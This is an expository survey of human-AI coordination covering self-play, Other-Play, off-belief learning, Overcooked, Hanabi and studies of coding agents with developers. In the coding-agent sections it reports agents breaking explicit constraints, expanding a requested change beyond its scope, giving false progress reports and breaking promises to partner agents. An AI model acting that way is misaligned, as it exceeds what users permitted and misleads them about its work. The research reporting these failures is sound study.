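# Coordination between AI agents and people: social intelligence, self-play training and the evidence from human partners

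## What human-AI coordination is and why it calls for social intelligence

Human-AI coordination is the problem of getting a person and an AI agent to fit their actions together on a task whose outcome depends on both. An agent is a program that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as the second cook in a video game, a robot that holds a surgeon's camera, or a language model that edits files and runs commands. Most agents train with copies of themselves or with simulated people before they work with a human partner, and researchers disagree about how much of that training carries over to real people.

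Software repair is an everyday example of human-AI coordination. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 professional developers at Microsoft use a coding agent on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) in code they had already contributed to. In one example, a developer pastes in a bug report. The agent searches the code, describes the fault and attempts a fix, then writes and runs a test when the developer asks for one. While reading through the edits, the developer finds that the agent has wrongly changed a function call, rejects that edit and moves on to the other five.

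The bug report in such a case describes a symptom, but not how large a change the developer would accept, which odd-looking lines other parts of the program rely on, or what the developer already knows. The agent has to infer these things or ask, and asking takes up the developer's time. The developers resolved about half of the issues. Those who worked in steps and revised the agent's output with it did better than those who handed over a whole issue at once. But the developers chose how to work, so easier issues may explain some of the difference.

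### Terms for shared tasks

Coordination means choosing actions that fit with what others do. Game theorists study it through games, meaning any situations where each participant's payoff depends on everyone's choices. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, as when two people carry a sofa together. In a mixed-motive game, their interests only partly overlap, as when two colleagues both want to meet but each prefers a different hour. According to *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), most real interactions are mixed-motive, and games of pure common interest are an easy case because they involve no bargaining, deception or mistrust. Some coordination happens without any shared goal. Gal and Grosz (2022), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car, which has to avoid other drivers even though it doesn't form a team with them.

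*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game that illustrates most of the remaining terms. Two strangers each choose one of ten identical levers. If they choose the same lever, they both get 1 point, and otherwise they get nothing. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every situation; "always pull the fourth lever" is a policy. J(π₁, π₂) is the average reward when one player follows policy π₁ and the other follows π₂. Any of the ten levers works equally well if both players settle on it, so the choice of lever is a convention, like driving on the left or on the right.

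In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself, and training adjusts π₁ and π₂ together to maximize J. The agent might settle on the fourth lever and score 1 every time. A second agent, trained separately, might settle on the seventh. Cross-play tests separately trained agents together, and these two would score 0. If such agents are equally likely to settle on each lever, their average score is 0.1 in cross-play, compared with 1 in self-play.

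A best response is the policy that scores highest with a given partner, so π₂ stays fixed and only π₁ varies. If the partner always pulls the seventh lever, the best response is to pull the seventh too. Hu and colleagues point out that if designers could predict people accurately, an agent could coordinate with them just by learning a best response to the prediction. Behaviour cloning can provide a rough prediction by training a model to copy the actions people took in recorded play. A model cloned from a hundred people's recorded lever choices would choose each lever about as often as they did. Designers can then train an agent with the clone, or test an agent with a clone in place of a person.

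Zero-shot coordination is coordination with a new partner at the first meeting. Hu and colleagues use the term in a strict sense, in which separate designers may agree beforehand on a learning algorithm but not on the policies it produces, and their agents then meet without practice. Suppose one of the ten levers pays only 0.9. Two players who each pick at random among the nine better levers match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both pick the 0.9 lever, they get 0.9, and they can both find it without having spoken because it is the only one with that payoff. This relies on the partner reasoning the same way, which a person, who was not produced by the same algorithm, may not do.

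Ad hoc teamwork is the wider problem of working with unfamiliar teammates of any origin without agreeing on a plan first. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced it with the example of a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several strangers run to help without knowing who has a phone, who has first-aid training or who speaks which language. Someone trained in first aid should examine the victim, unless another bystander turns out to be a doctor. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions that define the problem: the teammates have had no chance to coordinate beforehand, the agent cannot change how they behave or learn, and everyone shares an objective, though each may also have other goals. The survey treats zero-shot coordination as a special case in which all players receive identical rewards.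 An agent that joins a person at work usually faces the general problem rather than this special case.

### Definitions of social intelligence

Psychologists named the ability these situations demand long before anyone built AI agents. In 1920 Edward Thorndike defined social intelligence as skill in understanding and managing other people and in dealing with them wisely. Weis and Süß (2005), in *Social Intelligence*, note that this definition covers both understanding people and acting well among them, and that most later definitions keep only one of the two. Kihlstrom and Cantor (2000), in a chapter also titled *Social Intelligence*, explain that in 1987 they redefined the term as a person's fund of knowledge about the social world. By that definition, a language model that has read a great deal about human behaviour would rate highly even if it often interrupted its user at bad times.

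AI researchers mostly define social intelligence by what an agent can do. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to understand others, communicate effectively and coordinate actions. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) instead defines it by results, as the extent to which an agent achieves its objectives in settings that mix cooperation and competition, while communicating with others over time. Results are easier to score than understanding, but a good score can also come from analytical skill alone. Shoresh and colleagues checked for this by rerunning their games without communication. The differences between the models shrank, which suggests that the original games did measure something social.

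Social intelligence can be defined as the ability to reach goals among other agents by inferring what they know and want, adapting to them and communicating with them. The goal in this definition comes from Shoresh and colleagues, and the means come from the others.

Researchers have not settled whether social intelligence in people is separate from general intelligence. Weis and Süß report that scores on one early written test had correlations of up to 0.70 with verbal intelligence. Studies that rated how people behaved in an interview were somewhat better at finding a distinct ability, though not consistently. Written tests raise a similar problem with language models. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that the models' success on questions about other minds depends on how the tester phrases the task and does not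 establish sound social reasoning over a long interaction. This is a good reason to test agents by having them play with partners.

### Parts that a test can measure

Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024), in *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, divide social intelligence into six competencies: social perception, knowledge, memory, reasoning, creativity and interaction. For an agent on a shared task, it is more practical to divide it by what an observer can see.

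- Inferring beliefs and goals, which psychologists call theory of mind. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, give the example of a driver who sees other cars stopped ahead and concludes that a pedestrian is crossing, though the pedestrian is out of sight. A tester can ask the agent to predict its partner's next action and score the prediction. In practice the errors can be mundane. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, describe a developer who asked for pagination, meaning page-by-page navigation, and got infinite scroll.
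- Following or forming conventions. Cross-play measures whether two agents' conventions happen to agree. A harder test gives the agent a partner with a fixed convention and counts how many rounds it needs to pick the convention up.
- Adapting to skill. Stone and colleagues describe a footballer in a pick-up game who takes the centre of the field among weaker players and a supporting role among better ones. The corresponding test pairs one agent with strong and weak partners and looks for a change in its play.
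- Communicating. Understanding alone can leave the outcome open. In the Stag Hunt, a game discussed in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both may know every payoff and still be unsure which animal the other will go for. A message can settle it. Messages also have a cost, and Gal and Grosz consider a driving assistant that knows of a traffic jam on the way to a pharmacy. If the driver has dropped the idea of stopping there, the warning is only a distraction.
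- Knowing when to lead, follow or ask. Mirsky and colleagues (2026) put this as a choice between acting, asking, waiting, interrupting, refusing and handing over control. When the agent is the one assigning work to people, *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds the need for a mental model of each person and of the relationships within the team.

Leading can require a sacrifice, as in a problem that Stone and colleagues summarise. A teacher and a learner take turns pulling one of three slot-machine arms. The teacher knows the average payoff of every arm, while the learner starts with no such knowledge, can reach only the two worse arms, and always pulls whichever has the best average so far. If the teacher were alone, it would do best to pull the best arm every time. With a learner present, the teacher may do better by occasionally pulling a worse arm, because the learner sees the result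 and may switch to the better of its two arms. Whether the lesson is worth the lost payoff depends partly on how many rounds are left.

These parts may not matter equally. Shoresh and colleagues had eight language models play 928 games and scored each model on measures such as predicting others, being predictable, influencing others, planning and learning from earlier rounds. Together, the measures predicted which of two models would come out ahead with an accuracy of 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Influence, predictability and adaptability mattered more to the prediction than theory of mind or deep planning. But all the players were language models, and another language model rated influence and learning, so the ranking may well differ when one player is a person.

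### The case for social intelligence in deployed agents

Designers cannot retrain people to suit an agent. When two software agents coordinate badly, designers can train them further together, but joint training with human partners is often impossible (Mirsky and colleagues, 2022). People do learn, but in their own way and at their own pace, and the agent has to work with whichever person it is paired with. According to Gal and Grosz, early research on teamwork showed that designers had to build in the capacity for collaboration from the start because they could not add it later.

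People also differ from one another. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way? (2026)* covers 6,819 code changes that agents proposed and projects accepted. Core developers mostly gave agents documentation and testing work, and in review they suggested alternative solutions. Peripheral developers used agents for a broader range of tasks and were more inclined to accept a change before all the checks had finished. An agent that suits one group could easily irritate the other. Similarly, the camera robot in *A learning robot for cognitive camera control in minimally invasive surgery* learned from twenty operations by a single surgeon. Its share of good camera guidance rose from 38.6% to 56.2% as it gained experience, but it might not work as well for a surgeon with other habits.

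Working with experts is harder still because much of what they know is not written down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), one developer compared the AI to a new contributor and complained that it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits." Another explained that a line had to stay because of an unusual backward-compatibility case. The developers knew what data the code would handle, but the model did not, and they found this kind of background very hard to supply. An agent working with experts needs at least to recognize that it may lack relevant background.

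Being good at a task does not guarantee these abilities. Khatua and colleagues gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks in which each agent had to add its own feature to the same program, and the two features touched overlapping code. Agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that added both features. The paired agents sent vague or late messages, broke promises and held wrong beliefs about each other's plans. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since each paired agent worked in a separate copy of the code, while the single agent could see everything it had done. Khatua and colleagues suppose that working with people draws on the same abilities. This is plausible, but the experiment could not test it because both partners were machines.

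Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 real coding sessions for moments when a developer corrected or objected to the agent, and found 16,118 such episodes. In 38% of them the agent had broken an explicit constraint, in 27% it had misread the request, and in 10% it had done more than the developer asked for; an episode can fall into more than one category. One developer wanted only to let a single database column accept empty values, but the agent expanded the change into a full migration. These percentages are shares of the visible failures. They don't measure how often agents fail overall, because a developer who silently fixes the code leaves no trace in the chat.

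### The case that skill or human adaptation is enough

There are two serious reasons to doubt that agents need much social intelligence. One is that a strong enough agent may make up for poor coordination. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, acknowledge that mixed teams of people and AI had done well in the video games Dota and Capture the Flag, and suggest that the AI's individual ability may explain this. If so, better models would reduce the problem without special training in coordination. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, from September 2024 to April 2026, the overall rate of misalignment declined, which lends this view some support. However, broken constraints and false progress reports made up a growing share of the remaining misalignment, so progress was slower on the failures that concern the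 partner.

The other reason is that people adapt. They learn what an agent is good at, give it those jobs and check the rest. The developers in *Sharp Tools* who kept working with the agent to revise its output got more done, and core developers seem to have settled on a division of labour that suits them. Tang and colleagues found that about 90% of the episodes took effort and reduced trust but did no irreversible damage. But the record showed the problem being resolved in only 9% of episodes, and in nine out of ten of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

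Some of the disagreement is about the word "social". *Bridging the Socio-Emotional Gap* (2026) reports that technically proficient software practitioners see less need for social traits in an AI system. The same practitioners say that AI falls short of a true teammate because it lacks memory, adaptation and learning from context. So they still want several of the abilities listed above, even if they don't need the AI to be warm.

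How much an agent can achieve through skill alone probably depends on the task. A capable agent can make up for poor coordination if either partner could finish the job alone, but not if each holds something the other needs, such as an ingredient or a piece of information. The two games researchers use most to study coordination with people are Overcooked and Hanabi. Partners need each other in this way in some Overcooked kitchens and throughout Hanabi.

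### The rules of Overcooked and Hanabi

Overcooked is a commercial video game about cooks in a shared kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for research, which has only onions, dishes and soups. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it to a serving area. Each delivery gives every player a reward of 20, so this is a common-payoff game. At each timestep a player moves up, down, left or right, stays put, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of them, for instance to pick up an onion or set it on a counter. Onions and dishes never run out. The score is the total reward earned within a time limit. Carroll and colleagues used a limit of 400 timesteps. A score of 200 means the players delivered ten soups.

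Their five kitchens, or layouts, pose different problems:

- Cramped Room is so small that the players easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a shorter route to a different part of the job.
- Coordination Ring makes both players travel around a loop without blocking each other.
- Forced Coordination splits the kitchen so that neither player can serve a soup alone.
- Counter Circuit rewards passing onions across a counter over carrying them around it, a plan that players do not always spot.

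Carroll and colleagues illustrate a typical failure in Asymmetric Advantages. One soup is ready and a second pot still needs an onion. The best joint plan is for the person to add the onion while the agent delivers the soup, but the person is evidently about to fetch a dish. An agent that expects perfect play assumes the person will turn back for the onion, so it goes to fetch a dish too.

Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5 in each colour. Each player holds five cards in games of two or three players and four cards in larger games. Together they try to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player does one of three things:

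- Give a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. This spends one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token. The player then draws a new card.
- Play a card. If it is the next one in its stack, it stays there. If not, it goes to the discard pile and the team loses one of its three lives. Either way the player draws a replacement.

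Completing a stack also returns a token, but Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal the colour and rank of every card it needs to play. Players infer the rest from each other's intentions. If a teammate points out your only red card early in the game, when a red 1 would be useful, you can guess that it is a 1, since they would have little reason to mention it otherwise.

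Experienced players use a more advanced move called the finesse. Suppose the red stack is empty, the next player unknowingly holds the red 1, and the player after that holds the red 2. The first player hints at the 2 as though it were ready to play. The next player sees that it is not, wonders why anyone would give such a hint, and concludes that the missing red 1 must be among their own cards, usually the newest. They play it and the red 2 follows, so a single hint token gets two cards played. If the next player does not reason this way, the team loses a life.

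The game ends when the team completes all five stacks, when it loses its third life, or when the deck runs out and everyone has taken one last turn. A team with lives left scores one point for each card in the stacks, up to 25. Under the published rules, a team that has lost all three lives scores zero, but in much of the earlier research it kept the points for cards already played. A team that loses its last life with 18 cards in the stacks therefore scores 0 or 18 depending on the rule, and average scores from studies that used different rules are not directly comparable.

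## Theory: why a policy that works with itself can fail with a person

Programs trained through self-play have beaten the best human players at Go and poker, although they never played against people in training. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these programs played well against unfamiliar human opponents because the games are competitive, and that the same kind of training should work much less well when the person is a teammate.

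### Human mistakes in competition and in teamwork

Go and two-player poker are zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Carroll and colleagues give a small example. The agent moves left or right, and then the person does the same. The agent wants a high final score and the person wants a low one. The agent assumes that the person will reply well, so it moves right, where a good reply would leave it with 3, more than it would get on the left. But the person makes the wrong move, and the agent gets 7 instead of 3.

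In the matching example for a common-payoff game, both players want a high number. The agent moves left because that side contains an 8, which it expects the person to choose. The person again picks the wrong branch, and both players get 1, the worst result in the game. In both games, the agent assumed that the person would choose correctly. That assumption was harmless in the competitive game, since an error by the person could only help the agent, but the agent's plan in the common-payoff game depended on it.

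The protection that competition gives has a precise form. If J(π₁, π₂) now stands for the agent's own average payoff, and π₂ for its opponent's policy, the minimax value is

v = max over π₁ of [ min over π₂ of J(π₁, π₂) ]

The agent works out how badly each of its policies could do against the most damaging opponent, then picks the one with the best worst case. That policy averages at least v against anyone. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) points out that optimal policies in these games are also interchangeable, so two agents that train separately and learn different ones lose nothing when they play each other. Self-play in a large game only approximates an optimal policy, but which policies are optimal doesn't depend on who the opponent will be.

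One can calculate the same quantity for a team, but it is of little use. In the game with ten equal levers, the worst possible partner always avoids the agent's lever. The best defence is to pick at random, which secures an average of 0.1, while any two players who agree on a lever get 1. Real partners are not trying to lower the score, so planning for the worst one needlessly gives up most of the achievable score. The self-play score is no guarantee of performance with other partners, because it is the value of J(π₁, π₂) for one particular π₂. With a different partner, the result can be anything the game allows.

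### How self-play settles on arbitrary conventions

A self-play agent can fail even with a partner who makes no mistakes, unlike the person in Carroll and colleagues' example. Treutlein and colleagues describe robots that have to avoid collisions by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from different runs crash half the time.

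A payoff table shows why training does not find the cautious option. It comes from Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. (A Dec-POMDP is the standard mathematical model of a team whose members each see only part of the situation.) Both players choose at the same time and receive the same payoff:

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C |
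|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent plays C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The highest self-play score is 2, and an agent can reach it by always playing A or by always playing B. If half the training runs end in A and half in B, two separately trained agents score 2 half the time and −2 the other half, for an average of 0. Option C gives 1 with any partner, but an agent that plays only with its own copy scores higher with A or B.

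The lever game with a single 0.9 lever has the same structure. A self-play agent settles on one of the other nine, because it would score 0.1 less in every game with its copy if it pulled the 0.9 lever. It therefore averages about 0.11 with a partner from another training run, no better than two strangers picking among the nine at random. Agents trained with Other-Play, the method Hu and colleagues (2020) propose, all pull the 0.9 lever.

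| | Its own copy | Separately trained self-play partner | Separately trained Other-Play partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 1 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Other-Play agent | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Because mismatched choices score zero, the 0.9 lever is a good choice with a human partner only if that person is reasonably likely to pull it too. Suppose the partner pulls it with probability q and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine. The 0.9 lever then averages 0.9q and any other lever averages (1 − q)/9, so the 0.9 lever is better once q exceeds about 11%, which is a low threshold. But people might not spread their other choices evenly. If a third of them pull the leftmost lever and it is worth 1, an agent that does the same averages 0.33, and the 0.9 lever is better only if more than 37% of people choose it.

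Hanabi leaves far more room for arbitrary choices. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent that averaged 24.17 of 25 points when playing with a copy of itself. In its games, a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the newest card in the partner's hand was playable, and in over 80% of cases the partner played that card next. The convention is efficient because players usually know least about the card they have just drawn, and one hint is enough to show that it is playable. All the strongest agents in the study used two colours in this way. Foerster and colleagues estimate that roughly 40% of the agent's information came from conventions, and the rest from the literal content of hints and from counting cards.

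A person who receives the hint "red" from this agent learns only which cards are red. Conversely, a person might hint "red" to protect a valuable card, and the agent might respond by playing its newest card and losing a life. The rules give no reason to choose red and yellow for this purpose over green and blue, so the person cannot work out the convention from the game.

### Other-Play

Other-Play removes conventions of this kind by relabelling the partner's side of the game during training. A symmetry, written φ, is a relabelling of a game's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, a symmetry can shuffle the nine equal levers but has to leave the 0.9 lever where it is. In Hanabi it can rearrange the five colours, which gives 120 possibilities. It cannot exchange ranks, since a 1 and a 5 play different parts in the game. The two training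 objectives are:

- Self-play: maximize J(π₁, π₂)
- Other-Play: maximize the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all the game's symmetries φ

Here φ(π₂) is the partner's policy under the new labels. If π₂ pulls the fourth lever and φ swaps the fourth with the seventh, then φ(π₂) pulls the seventh. A policy of pulling the fourth lever scores 1/9 under the Other-Play objective, because relabelling sends the partner to each of the nine levers equally often. The policy of pulling the 0.9 lever still scores 0.9. In the payoff table above, always playing A earns the average of 2 and −2, which is 0, and always playing C earns 1.

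For Hanabi, Hu and colleagues' Other-Play method gave each player its own random rearrangement of the colours in every training game. One player's red might be the other's green, so a rule such as "red means play your newest card" no longer helped. Agents trained with an existing self-play method scored about 24 with their own copies but only 2.5 with separately trained agents. Adding Other-Play to that method raised the second score to 15.3.

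Other-Play assumes that the two designers know the game's symmetries beforehand, share no labels for its actions and states, and both use Other-Play. Hu and colleagues argue that, under these assumptions, it is the best learning rule the designers could agree on, and that neither could gain by switching rules alone.

People do not meet these conditions, partly because they rely heavily on labels. Two people who lose each other in New York City can often guess the same place to meet because some places are better known than others. Game theorists call such a choice a focal point. Other-Play is designed to ignore this kind of information, so it cannot learn that most people would pick a famous railway station, or the leftmost lever.

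Other-Play also leaves some arbitrary conventions in place. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to tell its partner to play the fifth card in its hand. This rule treats all colours alike, so rearranging the colours doesn't change it, but a person would find it as baffling as the rule about red and yellow. In a small test, people scored higher with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent, but the objective does not guarantee that result.

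### When Other-Play agents disagree with each other

Treutlein and colleagues found that Other-Play can fail even when both designers use it. In their counterexample, two players each choose one of two levers in each of two rounds. Matching earns them 1 point and failing to match loses them 1, and after the first round each player sees what the other chose. The levers are identical, so the players can only choose at random in the first round. If they match, they have two equally good options for the second round: both can repeat their choice, or both can switch to the other lever. If they fail to match, they choose at random again.

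The first round is worth 0 on average. The players match in it half the time, and when they do, they earn 1 in the second round, so either plan is worth 0.5 in total. But if one agent has learned to repeat and the other to switch, they always fail in the second round after matching in the first, so they average −0.5. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiments, Other-Play learned both plans equally well in different runs. The argument that Other-Play was the best rule assumed that its objective has a single best policy, but in this game it has two.

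Treutlein and colleagues repaired the method by adding a tie-breaking rule. Each designer trains several Other-Play policies, scores them with a function that all the designers share, and keeps the one with the highest score. The function can be an untrained neural network with random weights, as long as every designer generates the weights from the same random seed. A person could hardly take part in such an arrangement. The researchers proved that the rule solves the problem as they had formalized it, but they also regard this as a sign that the formalization is wrong, because zero-shot coordination was meant to work without arbitrary agreements such as a shared random seed.

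In some games, no choice among the Other-Play policies is sensible. Treutlein and colleagues built a game in which only one player has an extra, unrelated task in the last round. Under Other-Play, that difference determines which player should change levers after a failed match, though the extra task is no real reason to choose either player. They suggest that designers should be allowed to agree only on high-level ideas and not on code, parameters or seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and a detail is vague and that their proposal is not straightforward to formalize.

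There is some evidence that coding details matter less than this might suggest. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, wrote 22 variants of Other-Play for Yokai, a cooperative game that researchers have proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They trained eight agents with each variant and kept the 11 variants that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from different variants, a difference well within the margin of error. The study covers only one game and one method, and human partners differ from Other-Play agents in much more than coding details.

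Forkel and colleagues show that even ordinary self-play can avoid incompatible conventions if training rewards randomness strongly enough. Their method adds a bonus, weighted by α, for policies that spread their choices over many actions. They prove that when α is above some threshold, an idealized version of training always arrives at the same policy, wherever it starts, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. In the payoff table, A and B each average 1/3 with a partner who chooses at random, while C averages 1, so C looks best to both players if the bonus keeps them close to random. After training, the designer removes the leftover randomness by having the agent always take its most likely action.

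With this simple recipe, separately trained agents got almost perfect scores together in Hanabi, higher than with the specialized methods. So self-play as researchers usually run it tends strongly to produce arbitrary conventions, but it doesn't have to. In Yokai and in a toy game, however, the level of randomness that made all the runs agree also made the agents play very badly. The theorem also applies only to agents trained in the same way, so their shared policy may not resemble anything a person would do.

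### Off-belief learning

Other-Play restricts which conventions an agent can form. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) instead restricts what an agent may infer from its partner's past actions. Suppose a Hanabi player tells a partner that a card is green. If the two have agreed to name a colour only when the card is playable, the hint also means "play this". Off-belief learning starts with an agent that uses only the literal information, that the card is green, and then adds further meaning in controlled steps.

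The method needs a fixed base policy, written β here. The agent interprets everything that has already happened as if all players had been following β, but it plans on the basis that everyone will follow the new policy π from now on. Let o be what the agent has seen so far and h a complete history of the game, including the hidden cards. The value of an action a is then

Q(a | o) = the average, over histories h drawn from P(h | o, β), of the total reward from taking a and then following π

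and the new policy prefers actions with higher values:

π(a | o) = exp(Q(a | o) / T) / Σ exp(Q(a′ | o) / T)

The sum runs over all available actions a′. T is a "temperature", and as it approaches zero the agent simply takes the best action.

β affects the policy through the belief P(h | o, β). If β chooses actions at random, the agent can infer nothing about why a partner chose a particular hint. It still learns from the hint that a card is green, but it cannot conclude from the hint that the card is playable. Hu and colleagues (2021) call the resulting policy grounded.

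"Off-Belief Learning" describes a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn a light on or leave it off, end the game for 1 point, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Bob then either guesses, which wins or loses 10 points, or stops for 0.5. Agents trained by self-play learn a code in which "on" means cat in some training runs and dog in others. When agents from different runs are paired, they win 10 about half the time and lose 10 the other half. For agents trained with off-belief learning, the light carries no information. Guessing from it would earn Bob 0 on average, so he would stop for 0.5. Alice therefore removes the barrier, Bob guesses correctly, and every pair of separately trained agents gets 10 − 5 = 5 points.

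The split between past and future is essential. An agent that expected Bob to keep acting at random would not give up points to show him the pet, because he would not use the information. It would end the game for 1 point, as agents that Hu and colleagues trained on that assumption did.

After training produces a grounded policy (level 1), designers can use it as the new β to train level 2, then use level 2 to train level 3, and so on. A level-2 agent assumes its partner has been acting sensibly on literal information. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner sees a problem with it. In Hanabi, level-1 agents from different runs averaged 20.9 points together without any conventions, and level-4 agents averaged 23.8.

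Hu and colleagues (2021) proved that off-belief learning leads to one policy for a given β and T. Separately trained agents should therefore agree without knowledge of the game's symmetries, provided their designers use the same β and train the same number of levels. The proof requires players to take turns. In a game with a single simultaneous choice, there is no past to interpret and the method becomes identical to self-play, so it does not solve the lever game as it stands. Designers can treat one player as moving first, but which player they choose may change the result.

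With a person, the method also assumes that human conventions resemble the ones that develop level by level from literal play. Results with a model cloned from human games give this some support, since higher levels scored better with it than level 1 did, though still far below their scores with each other. Hu and colleagues (2021) note that their agents lack important features of human coordination. People adapt to each other and introduce new conventions in the middle of a game, while the agents' conventions are fixed in advance.

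### Human conventions that the levels do not reach

Two studies from 2026 compare off-belief agents with people directly. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) calculate how often a played card in Hanabi should fail if the player uses only the literal hints and the visible cards. Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue with a rank of 2 or more, while the red stack stands at 1 and the blue stack at 3. After the player rules out the copies in view, eight possible cards remain, and only three of them would fit: one red 2 and two blue 4s. The literal chance of failure is therefore 5/8. The convention gap is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual failure rate. A large positive gap means that the partner's choice of hints conveyed more than the hints' literal content, although a partner who tends to point out playable cards will also produce one.

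In 425 games from a public Hanabi site, the gap between human partners was 26.2 percentage points. For off-belief agents, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. Judged only by the size of this gap, adding levels removes most of the difference between agents and human players.

In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) then broke the gap down by situation. People and the higher levels both treat a colour hint as a signal that the card is playable. In the situations that people and agents share, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2, so the later levels made the agents little more like people. The largest difference was in hints that point to a card other than the one they touch, as in the finesse. After a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61 points for people and 14 for level 5. In the clearest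 case, people played a card that no hint had touched, just after their partner had pointed to a different one. They failed 6% of the time, while the literal reading predicted about 70%.

Level-5 agents rarely attempted such plays. Skill does not explain the difference, because the agents scored higher, averaging 24.2 points in their own games compared with 18.5 for the people. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the fixed base policy caused it. An agent at each level interprets a hint as if an agent one level below had given it. If the lower-level agent never used a hint about one card to point to another, the higher-level agent has no reason to look for that meaning. The people in these games belong to a community that publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers. Casual players might use the finesse much less, but they would then have other habits that the agents also did not learn.

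### Learning to cooperate from recorded behaviour

If designers cannot predict what people will do from a game's rules or symmetries, they can use records of human behaviour. The obvious approach is to train an agent as a best response to a model of human play, but Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) warn in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* that the agent may exploit gaps in the model and confuse real people. In *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025) ask what an agent would need to learn if people adapt to their partners and already know how to cooperate with one another.

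Their motivating example is a team leader who teaches an AI assistant to be considerate towards colleagues. The assistant still sends curt updates under pressure and hands out work unfairly, so the colleagues stop telling it about their constraints, and it never asks. Records of people working with people may contain no cases of colleagues withholding information in this way, so an agent that merely imitates those records would have no example of how to respond.

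Çelikok and colleagues model a working relationship as a game that two players repeat for n rounds. Each player has a private type that represents their preferences about how to do the work. In each round, each player receives a payoff between 0 and 1, and the two payoffs can differ, unlike in Hanabi. They base their account of social intelligence on two properties.

**Consistency** means that a player does not keep doing badly when a simple alternative was available. Let aₜ and bₜ be the player's and the partner's actions in round t, and let G be the player's payoff. The player's regret is

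R = max over a of Σₜ [ G(a, bₜ) − G(aₜ, bₜ) ]

A player's regret, R, is how much more it would have earned by taking the single best fixed action in every round, given what the partner did. A player is consistent if its average regret over n rounds, R/n, is at most a small number ε with probability at least 1 − δ, for every type and every partner.

Two players are **compatible** if, with probability at least 1 − δ, each one's average payoff comes within ε of what it would earn in some efficient Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Çelikok and colleagues call an equilibrium efficient if no other equilibrium would be better for both players. A set of players is a socially intelligent class if every player is consistent and every pair is compatible.

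The lever game, repeated over many rounds, shows how the properties differ. A self-play agent that always pulls the fourth lever is compatible with its own copy, since both earn 1 in every round. It is not consistent, because with a partner who always pulls the seventh lever it earns nothing, when it could have earned 1 per round by switching to that lever. Conversely, two players who have settled on the 0.9 lever have no regret, because switching alone would earn 0. But they are not compatible if ε is below 0.1, because both could earn 1 by switching together to another lever. The 0.9 lever is an excellent choice for a single meeting without labels, but partners with time to adapt can do better.

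Çelikok and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to cooperate from records of a population only if its members are both consistent and compatible. If they are only consistent, they may have settled into inefficient habits and have no reason to reveal their preferences, so the records may contain no good cooperation. If they are only compatible, they may cooperate perfectly after some opening exchange and then punish any deviation for the rest of the relationship. A newcomer would have to copy them without mistakes, and the data needed for this grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

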